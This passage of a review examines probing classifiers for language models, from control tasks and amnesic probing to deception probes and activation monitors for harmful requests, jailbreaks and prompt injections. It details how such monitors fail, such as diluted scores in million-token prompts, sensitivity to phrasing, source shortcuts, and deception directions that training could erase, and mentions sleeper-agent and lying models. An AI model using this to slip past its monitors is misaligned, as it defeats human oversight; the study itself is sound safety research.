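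No network has learned that "run" is an adjective, so the probe has to memorise it. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between its two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are some of the results on the first layer of ELMo, a language model of 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
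| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes performed almost equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have learned almost any set of tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes from overfitting, did not reliably help. The more flexible probe also often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, apparently because it had combined the final "s" with other signs of a proper name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

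Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe for parts of speech was about as accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 20.6. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe had to rely on other information, which suggests that the layer had learned something about parts of speech.

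Those figures also show a weakness in the idea, which is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Subtracting each selectivity from its accuracy gives 75.7% on random tags for the untrained network and 65.2% for ELMo's second layer, with the same linear probe. If control accuracy measured only the probe, the two would be equal. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after an odd result. Its probe, which works through prompts, scored 74.5% on random tags and so was the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

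Each word must also keep the same random label wherever it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, teaches selectivity but describes the control task only as assigning random labels to inputs. If every occurrence of a word got a fresh label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen text, however much it had memorised. Control accuracy would then be at chance for every probe, so a probe that had memorised everything would look as selective as any other.

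Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. This is an obstacle for monitors, since harm and deception are properties of a request or a conversation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to adapt them. Its probes predict whether an activation vector copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed in bringing out an answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all vectors at the same position one random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so a probe can learn only how often each position succeeds. Against this second control, selectivity, measured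 here as a difference in AUROC, was positive for all 50 probes. It averaged 0.284 on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 on a slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 model.

### Counting the effort

Two probes can be equally accurate even when one found a simple pattern and the other memorised a long list. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the difference in bits, as the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels from a sender who has both the activations and the labels to a receiver who has only the activations.

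With 45 equally likely tags, each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. A probe shortens the message, because a label to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99. But the receiver needs the probe as well. The sender can transmit its weights, or the two can build it together. In that version, called online coding, the sender transmits a first small block of t₁ labels without a probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block, the sender uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible labels, the total is

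L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A pattern that shows up after a few examples saves bits on all the later blocks. A list of exceptions keeps costing bits until the probe has seen each one.

Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo's first layer with a large, unselective probe. It was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The message took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones when it included the probe's weights, and 96 and 515 with online coding. Without any probe it would have taken about 5,100. The random tags therefore took about five times as much effort, which the difference of under 6 points in accuracy doesn't show. The measure also changed little with the size of the probe, so researchers don't have to search for the most selective settings. Language researchers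 still use it, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Belinkov reports that Tiago Pimentel and colleagues disagreed with the preference for simple probes. They argued that anyone who wants to know how much information the activations contain should use the most complex probe available, since a weaker one can only underestimate it. This argument holds for measuring information, but it helps less with finding out what the network learned, because the words themselves already contain nearly all the information about their grammar.

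### Removing a concept to see if it matters

A selective probe with a short description length still shows only that a concept is easy to read from the activations. The network might never use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by taking concepts out. They worked with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech.
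2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest answer.
4. Pass the altered activations on to the part of BERT that predicts words, and see how much its accuracy falls.

Removing anything at all might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

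| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest answer) | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% (13%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 94% (86%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

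Probes could find phrase boundaries in BERT's activations well above the guessing rate, yet BERT predicted words slightly better when that information was removed. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a model doesn't always use the information a probe can read.

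The result also depends on whether BERT's input includes the word it is predicting, as it did in the table. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, somewhat more than removing random directions did. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in layers before the point where they intervened.

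Belinkov's review collects evidence for and against the idea that probes find information a model uses. In 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, so that probe had found something the model used. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help the models, but probes sometimes found it anyway. Belinkov recommends setting upper and lower bounds for a probe's accuracy, using controls, and intervening on the model if the claim is about what the model uses.

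### Truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied probing to an alignment problem. A model may write falsehoods because it imitates people who are wrong, or because its raters reward whatever sounds right. If people can't check the model's answers, they can't label examples for a probe. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for truth by using the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

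Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes–no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

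loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to a number close to 1. Without the second term, the probe could minimize the loss by answering 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested this on ten data sets covering questions, sentiment and topics, with six models. Their averages exclude one model, T0, which had been trained on most of the test material.

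| Method | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that half are "Yes" | 67.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
| Direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most variably | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression with the correct labels | 83.7% |

The method can't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one, so these figures use whichever assignment scored higher on each test set. Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify the true group without labels but did not need it for their evaluation.

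They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, for example that life expectancy in the United States is 10 years. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations therefore seem to hold information about the truth that its answers don't reflect. But starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual rather than because the model imitated falsehoods.

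The main objection to the method is that a probe could have a loss close to zero without finding truth, because other properties also flip between a statement and its negation, such as what most people would answer or what the text's author believes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the last word. The method then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which it may not be.

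Replies appeared quickly, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) cites *Still no lie detector for language models*, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, and *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*. The results of Burns and colleagues fit the thesis in that last title. Taking the direction of greatest variation in the differences between "Yes" and "No" versions scored 70.1%, so the special loss contributed about one point.

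Burns and colleagues met some of the older standards for probing but not others. They used logistic regression with labels as an upper bound, as Belinkov recommends. They also checked that a probe trained on one data set worked on others, which makes it less likely that the probe had learned a quirk of one set. Their method trains probes without labels, so the probes can't memorise them, and this avoids much of the problem that control tasks address. But they did not compare their models with untrained ones, or remove the direction they found to see whether the models' answers changed. Both tests bear directly on whether a direction amounts to the model's knowledge. Their paper cites a 1936 paper on linear classification but none of the probing studies of 2015 to 2021.

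Burns and colleagues did not test models that were actively lying because they knew of no way to set up such a test. They suggested lie detection as a good test for future work.

### What a monitor has to show

Later researchers did set up such tests, mostly with labels. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe for sleeper agents targeted models with a planted backdoor. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) cites later work on strategic deception, in which a model acts as an agent over several turns, as a sign that such probes aren't limited to backdoors. The best-known paper on the subject is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Its probes are linear, the form Hewitt and Liang had found the most selective.

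Whether deception probes need the rest of the older safeguards depends on what the probes are for. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) distinguishes conventional classifiers, which have to perform well on real data, from probing classifiers, which measure how easy a property is to decode. An activation monitor is built like a probing classifier but used as a conventional one. If it flags requests for stolen passwords and passes harmless requests, its owner has no reason to care whether its accuracy comes mainly from the probe or from the language model. The monitor can also rely on a signal that the model never uses, as long as that signal predicts what the monitor is meant to detect.

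The safeguards still have some use for the builder of a monitor, though for different reasons:

| Safeguard | Original purpose | Use for a monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | To separate what the model learned from what its input already contains | If the untrained network does as well, a simple text classifier might too |
| Control task | To separate what the activations make available from what the probe memorised | Low selectivity is a warning that the probe may depend on particular words or topics |
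| Description length | To measure how hard a property is to extract | To estimate how many labelled examples the probe will need |
| Removing the concept | To find out whether the model uses it | To find out whether the signal could disappear while the model's behaviour stays the same |

The last row matters most for deception. BERT predicted words just as well without information about phrase boundaries. If a deception probe reads a direction that the model doesn't use, further training could erase that direction without making the model any more honest, and the monitor would stop detecting deception. If the model needs the direction to deceive, erasing it should interfere with the deception. Erasing the direction as a test isn't necessary to show that a monitor works today, but it would help in judging how long the monitor will keep working.

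The older standards apply in full when someone makes a claim about the model itself. The claim "this model knows that it is lying" requires evidence that the probe has found the model's own representation of lying and that the model uses it. A fair test set is enough to settle a claim about the probe as a classifier, such as "this probe flags 90% of deceptive replies".

Recent work on deception still follows some of the older practices. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes of increasing complexity, on the hypothesis that linear ones may be too simple to detect deception reliably. One of the simple probes needs no fitting because its direction runs between the average deceptive activation and the average honest one, much like the parameter-free methods that Belinkov suggested to avoid some of these problems. Another method asks the model afterwards whether its last reply was deceptive.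 For this method, the paper also trains a new probe on half of each test set and scores it on the other half, which gives a rough upper bound on performance. *Telling FIBS* likewise tests both linear probes and small neural networks with 256 hidden units, reading six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. Hewitt and Liang would have expected networks of that size to memorise a good deal. This is a problem for a monitor only if what the networks memorise fails to hold for new data, and probes do often fail on new data.

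*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio as well as Hewitt and Liang, so at least some people who build deception probes know of the older work.

### Dictionaries of features against plain probes

If a monitor is meant to predict, a new kind of probe has to predict better than the old kind. Probes that use sparse autoencoders seemed likely to do so. These networks break activations into separate features, many of which appear to correspond to concepts that people can name. A probe that selected among these features might therefore need fewer examples and be harder to mislead than one that works on raw activations.

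Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 data sets, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines and detecting text written by ChatGPT. For each text, they took the activation vector of the last token in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and converted it into dictionary entries. They trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 entries whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

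When many probes and dictionaries are compared, some combination will win on any given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to choose the best method for each data set, then checked whether adding dictionary probes to the candidates improved the test results. With plentiful data, dictionary probes did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 data sets, and adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them gave no meaningful gain with few examples or unequal classes either. Validation data would have been misleading where some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, so in those cases they compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression. The dictionary probe did no better with wrong labels and was often worse when the test data differed.

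In one case, a single dictionary entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The entry had seemed to represent the concept of a living room, but it responded mainly to the English words.

An earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for dictionary probes, on one data set. It took the highest value of each entry over all the tokens instead of using only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their data sets, the share on which dictionary probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the plain probes were still reading only the last token. They then gave the plain probes all the tokens x₁, …, xₙ as well, through a probe with two learned vectors, q and v:

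score = a₁(v·x₁) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ), where (a₁, …, aₙ) = softmax(q·x₁, …, q·xₙ)

The vector q sets how much each token counts, and v sets in which direction. Dictionary probes beat this competitor in only 8.7% of cases. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Jack Gallifant and colleagues in which dictionary probes beat plain ones on safety-related data, but there too the plain probes read only a single token.

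Another possible advantage of dictionary entries is that people can inspect them. In the data set of human and ChatGPT texts, one entry had an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation, which led the researchers to find that the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks would not have revealed this flaw, since they measure memorising rather than shortcuts. But the plain probe also revealed it once the researchers ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it, too, responded most to punctuation.

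Kantamneni and colleagues say these results don't show that sparse autoencoders are useless. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a linear probe only a little, because the probe can already combine any directions it needs. Eight sparse autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 showed a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

The paper's main safeguard, comparing the new method with a baseline developed just as carefully, is a general principle of machine learning. The comparison with an untrained network has reappeared separately in *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, a 2025 paper by Thomas Heap and colleagues. The claim in its title is close to what Zhang and Bowman found with probes seven years earlier.

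## Probes that fail on data from a new source

A classifier can often tell which collection a photograph came from, even when every collection was meant to be varied. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 photographs from each of twelve collections, then tested it on new photographs from the same collections. It named the right collection 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training examples.

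The collections differ partly in subject matter, since some contain more city streets and others more open country. But the classifier also identified the source of cropped car pictures from five collections 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The car pictures differed too. For example, one collection had more side views, and another had many racing cars.

Researchers often test a probe on held-out examples from the same collections they trained it on. A probe that has learned patterns specific to those collections will pass this test even if it has learned nothing about harm.

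### Recognisers away from home

Torralba and Efros also trained a car recogniser on each of six picture collections and tested every recogniser on all six. The table gives some of the results as average precision, which is high when a recogniser ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them.

| Trained on | Tested on the same collection | Average on the other five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
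| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| Average of all six | 53.4 | 27.5 |

The recogniser that scored by far the highest on the collection it was trained on was one of the worst on the others. But these drops partly reflect how hard each test is. A person recogniser trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other collections, because people were much easier to find in two of them.

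Torralba and Efros suggested four causes. Collections select different scenes, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, and labellers disagree about what a word covers. The fourth cause, which they thought was the most neglected, is the "negative set", the training pictures that do not contain the object. Almost every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a recogniser may learn to find water unless its training data include plenty of rivers and lakes without boats. When they tested car detectors with negative pictures from all six collections instead of one, the scores for three of the collections fell by 16% to 20%.

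At the time, Torralba and Efros found almost no papers that tested recognisers across collections. On the paper's web page, they listed the few "heroic efforts" they had since learned of.

Larger collections have not removed dataset bias. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated an earlier test in which a classifier must name the collection an image came from. With three huge collections of web images, a modern network was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for chance. They also split a single collection at random into mock collections. A network could tell these apart only by memorising the images, which soon became intractable as they added more. The real collections therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images.

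### Labels that show in the wording

Text data can reveal their labels even more directly. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied a standard test called SNLI. Its makers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences, one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. A model must identify which of these relations a sentence has to its caption.

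Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that never saw the captions. It still got 67% right, against 34% for always giving the most common answer, because the workers had taken shortcuts. To write a false sentence, they often added "nobody" or "no", or changed "dog" to "cat". For a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for one that might be true, they added a reason, such as "to catch a stick". The best full model they tested scored 86.5% overall, but only 72.7% on the examples that the simple classifier got wrong.

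Filtering out easy examples doesn't necessarily help. For example, deleting every false sentence containing "no" makes the word a sign that a sentence is true or possible. Gururangan and colleagues thought it might be better to balance such clues across the labels.

Sentences written by language models contain the same kind of clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found that classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI. This is a concern for monitors because their builders increasingly get training prompts from language models, and a test set written by a second model may contain the same clues as the training set.

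The closest precedent for a harm monitor is the detection of abusive posts. Researchers have tested these detectors across data sets since 2018, and *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reviews the results. They usually report F1 scores, which combine the share of abusive posts found with the share of alarms that were right. In one comparison of four data sets, F1 fell by 2 to 30 points on data from a new source. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) puts the most common drop at 20 to 40 points.

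Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, found the boat problem in text. Many of the harmless comments in a widely used Wikipedia data set were about topics specific to Wikipedia. Removing those comments from the training data improved detection on other data sets without making it worse on the original one.

### Harmful requests from another collection

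Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for harmful requests in the same way, using seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took the activation vector of each request's last token at the last layer and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, which made two probes per model and fourteen in all.

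| Test data | Share classified correctly, lowest to highest probe |
| --- | --- |
| New examples from the training collections | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.4% to 43.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0% to 30.5% |

Probes trained on HarmBench itself scored about 99%, so HarmBench is not simply a harder test. Larger models didn't help. When the harmful training examples came from BeaverTailsEval, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama detected 13% of HarmBench, compared with 29% for the probe on the 8-billion version.

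Wang and colleagues summarise the loss on unfamiliar data as 15 to 99 percentage points, but the loss on Dolly was only 4.2 to 20.8 points. The probes therefore erred more by missing harmful requests than by flagging harmless ones. A detector that labelled everything harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench, and the worst probes came close to this. They had apparently learned to recognise one collection of harmful requests and pass almost everything else. Even so, the probes flagged between 5% and 21% of Dolly's harmless instructions, which is far too many for a public chatbot.

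Three further experiments examined what the probes had learned. The first replaced the activations with counts of words and short phrases, using naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers. It scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%. Since word counts alone do this well, a probe's high score on the same data is poor evidence that it has found anything deeper. The result doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words, because the comparison covered only familiar data.

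In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites without changing their meaning. For AdvBench and HarmBench, the share that the probes correctly classified as harmless rose from 21–37% to 83–100%, so the probes had been responding largely to the phrasing.

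The third experiment used questions such as "How to kill a Python process", which are harmless but contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these. Control tasks would not have exposed either problem.

The rewrites are an imperfect test because some may have made little sense. GPT-4o was told to substitute similar-sounding words, with the example of turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A more important limitation is that the probes' harmless training examples all came from a single collection of ordinary instructions. Nothing in those examples showed that a blunt "How to make…" can be harmless, so the probes may have learned to treat the phrasing itself as a sign of harm.

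Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". Their evidence is that logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewrites, and that probes on early, middle and late layers all did badly on AdvBench. But these tests varied the classifier and the layer while keeping the same narrow training data, so they can't rule out the data as the cause.

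The models did far better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether a request was harmful, the models were right on at least 96.5% of HarmBench and 99.8% of Dolly and Alpaca. The prompt seems to matter, because in a later study the same 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged only 86% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. Still, the model could evidently work out the answer when asked, while a probe reading its activations on the request alone had mostly missed it.

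### Leaving out whole data sets

The later study is by Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, who trained probes on many sources instead of two. He collected 18 data sets with 105,000 prompts in all. Besides plain harmful requests, they cover jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in material such as an email that the model has to read. After merging two similar sets, he applied a test called leave-one-dataset-out:

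1. Remove one data set entirely.
2. Train the probe on all the others.
3. Test it on the one removed.
4. Repeat until every data set has had its turn.

Fomin took the procedure from research on domain generalisation, which studies how well classifiers perform on data from new sources. He compared it with ordinary cross-validation, which pools all the data sets before holding out a fifth of the examples.

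| Model | AUROC, sources mixed | AUROC, source left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gap is between 8 and 16.5 points on a 100-point AUROC scale. Some of it may arise because the last column pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own data well.

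The averages combine very uneven results. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of one set of injections delivered through software tools but only 42.8% of HarmBench. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of those tool injections.

The probes may have learned to recognize where a prompt came from instead of whether it was malicious. Six of the 17 data sets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for most of them the source reveals the label. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source, and it was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's raw activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder. But single-label data sets can't fully explain the failure, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five of the data sets that mix both kinds of prompt when the source was left out of training.

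Fomin then looked for the particular features responsible. If a feature has weight w in the full probe and weight w₋ᵢ when data set i is missing from the training data, its retention is

r = min over i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

A feature whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one data set is left out has a retention of 0.125, so most of its apparent value depended on that data set. Among the 50 most heavily weighted autoencoder features for Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Yet removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Filtering SNLI runs into a similar problem, since deleting one clue leaves others in place.

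Known remedies did not help Fomin either. In computer vision, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, split a recogniser's weights into a part specific to each data set and a part common to all. Fomin tried something similar with Llama, removing the 16 directions in its activations that best identified the source. This lowered overall accuracy on left-out data sets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made no difference. Detection improved by 21 points on a set of email attacks but fell by 34 on the tool injections.

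The directions that identify the source seem to overlap with those that indicate harm. This overlap is hard to avoid when nearly all the malicious emails in the training data come from one place, because nothing in such data can separate "malicious" from "collected there". Fomin tried seven remedies, including adversarial training and several ways of reweighting the examples. The best one raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

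These probes still had some use on new sources. At a stricter threshold, the Llama probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts from data sets it was not trained on, about the same as Llama Guard's 3.0%. The probe caught 53% of injections hidden in outside material, compared with 27% for Llama Guard. But it caught only 65% of plain harmful requests, while Llama Guard caught 97%.

### A short request in a million tokens

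Kramár and colleagues had trouble with a shift in prompt length rather than source. They trained their cyberattack-detection probes on prompts of under 10,000 tokens. In one test, they placed harmful requests before, after or between whole code repositories, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. An ordinary linear probe missed 99% of these attacks.

The probe fails because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the scores of the harmful tokens. Suppose that 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a request of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5, and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1. The windowed perplexity filter was a response to the same problem.

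Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this but causes false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and the scores are independent, a harmless prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance of setting off the alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

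| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks spread over several turns missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, learned weight for each token | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
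| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new design but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for such prompts don't fit in the processors' memory.

The new way of combining token scores was one of four remedies. Another was to search about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. This search closed roughly half the gap between an ordinary attention probe and the best possible performance. Both designs the researchers kept also used something like a maximum over tokens, which AlphaEvolve found by itself.

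The third remedy was to train each probe from 100 random starting points and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data. This typically reduced test error by only 0.003, while changing from the linear probe to the best design reduced it by 0.039. Test error here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Finally, the researchers sent the cases where the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything, although the error bars are wide.

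No detector was best in every test. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those a language model had disguised as stories. The moving-average probe missed far fewer of both, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The researchers could fix the failure on long prompts because they knew what would change. A harmful request means much the same with a code repository attached, and they only had to change how the probe combined token scores. A new source of requests may change the wording, the topic and the definition of harm at once, and the probe's builder usually can't predict which changes will matter.

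### Asking the model to classify

If a model can recognise a harmful request when prompted to, a monitor might add that prompt before reading the activations. Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing found in 2025 that adding a description of the task to the prompt improved probes on GPT-4o. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested this on data from new sources, using 13 data sets and three open models.

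The system adds a short instruction after the user's request, asking the model to begin its reply with "Input is" followed by "malicious" or "benign". A linear probe reads the activations at the last token of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction and answers the original request, so the user sees no difference and little extra computation is needed.

David and Fomin also tried instructions with different parts left out. In one, they told the model only to read the message carefully. In another, they asked it to classify the input as "A" or "B" without saying what the letters meant. The table gives the AUROC for Llama on data sets left out of training, with the malicious prompts in each ranked against the same pool of harmless ones.

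| Data set | No instruction | "Read carefully" | Classes A and B | Malicious or benign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 0.809 | 0.884 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| Deepset (prompt injections) | 0.800 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.909 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 0.828 | 0.634 | 0.854 | 0.839 |
| Average of nine data sets | 0.898 | 0.893 | 0.934 | 0.936 |

The instruction to classify raised the average by 3.8 points out of 100 on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and only 0.6 on Qwen, whose probes were already doing well. On the first two data sets in the table, most of the gain came from adding any instruction, not from asking the model to classify. The classify instruction's average advantage over "read carefully" is largely due to Mosscap, where "read carefully" lowered scores a lot. The median advantage on Llama was 1.8 points.

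Meaningless classes worked almost as well as real ones, which is odd. If the probe were detecting the model's classification of the request as malicious or not, naming the real classes should have made a large difference to the ranking. Naming them did matter when the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the Llama probe caught 24% of HarmBench with no instruction, 5% with the meaningless classes and 45% with the real ones.

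David and Fomin have only a partial explanation. On Gemma, the direction from harmless to malicious activations differed for nearly every source of attacks until an instruction was added, which made the directions line up. But adding "read carefully" or even an irrelevant fact about the ocean also made the Gemma direction transfer better to new sources, and on Llama and Qwen the direction transferred well even without an instruction. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself, and all their data are short chat-style prompts.

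Their AUROC of 0.809 on HarmBench without any instruction means that a harmful request usually scored above a harmless one. Yet Fomin's probe, on the same model and layer, recognised only 43% of HarmBench at the standard threshold. So some of the collapse came from a threshold that was wrong for the new source rather than from a lack of signal. Setting a better threshold requires examples from that source.

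### What the older work could have predicted

A reader of the older studies could have predicted that probes would lose accuracy on new sources, that a classifier could identify each source from the activations, and that probes trained on harmless examples from a single source would learn the wrong distinction. Removing individual shortcuts had also looked unpromising since 2018. The size of the loss was harder to predict. Wang and colleagues' probes did much worse than most abuse detectors had, partly because each probe learned from one harmful dataset and one harmless one. The older studies also gave no reason to expect that a probe on a model's activations would fail even though the model could classify requests almost perfectly when asked, or that a classification instruction with no content would help.

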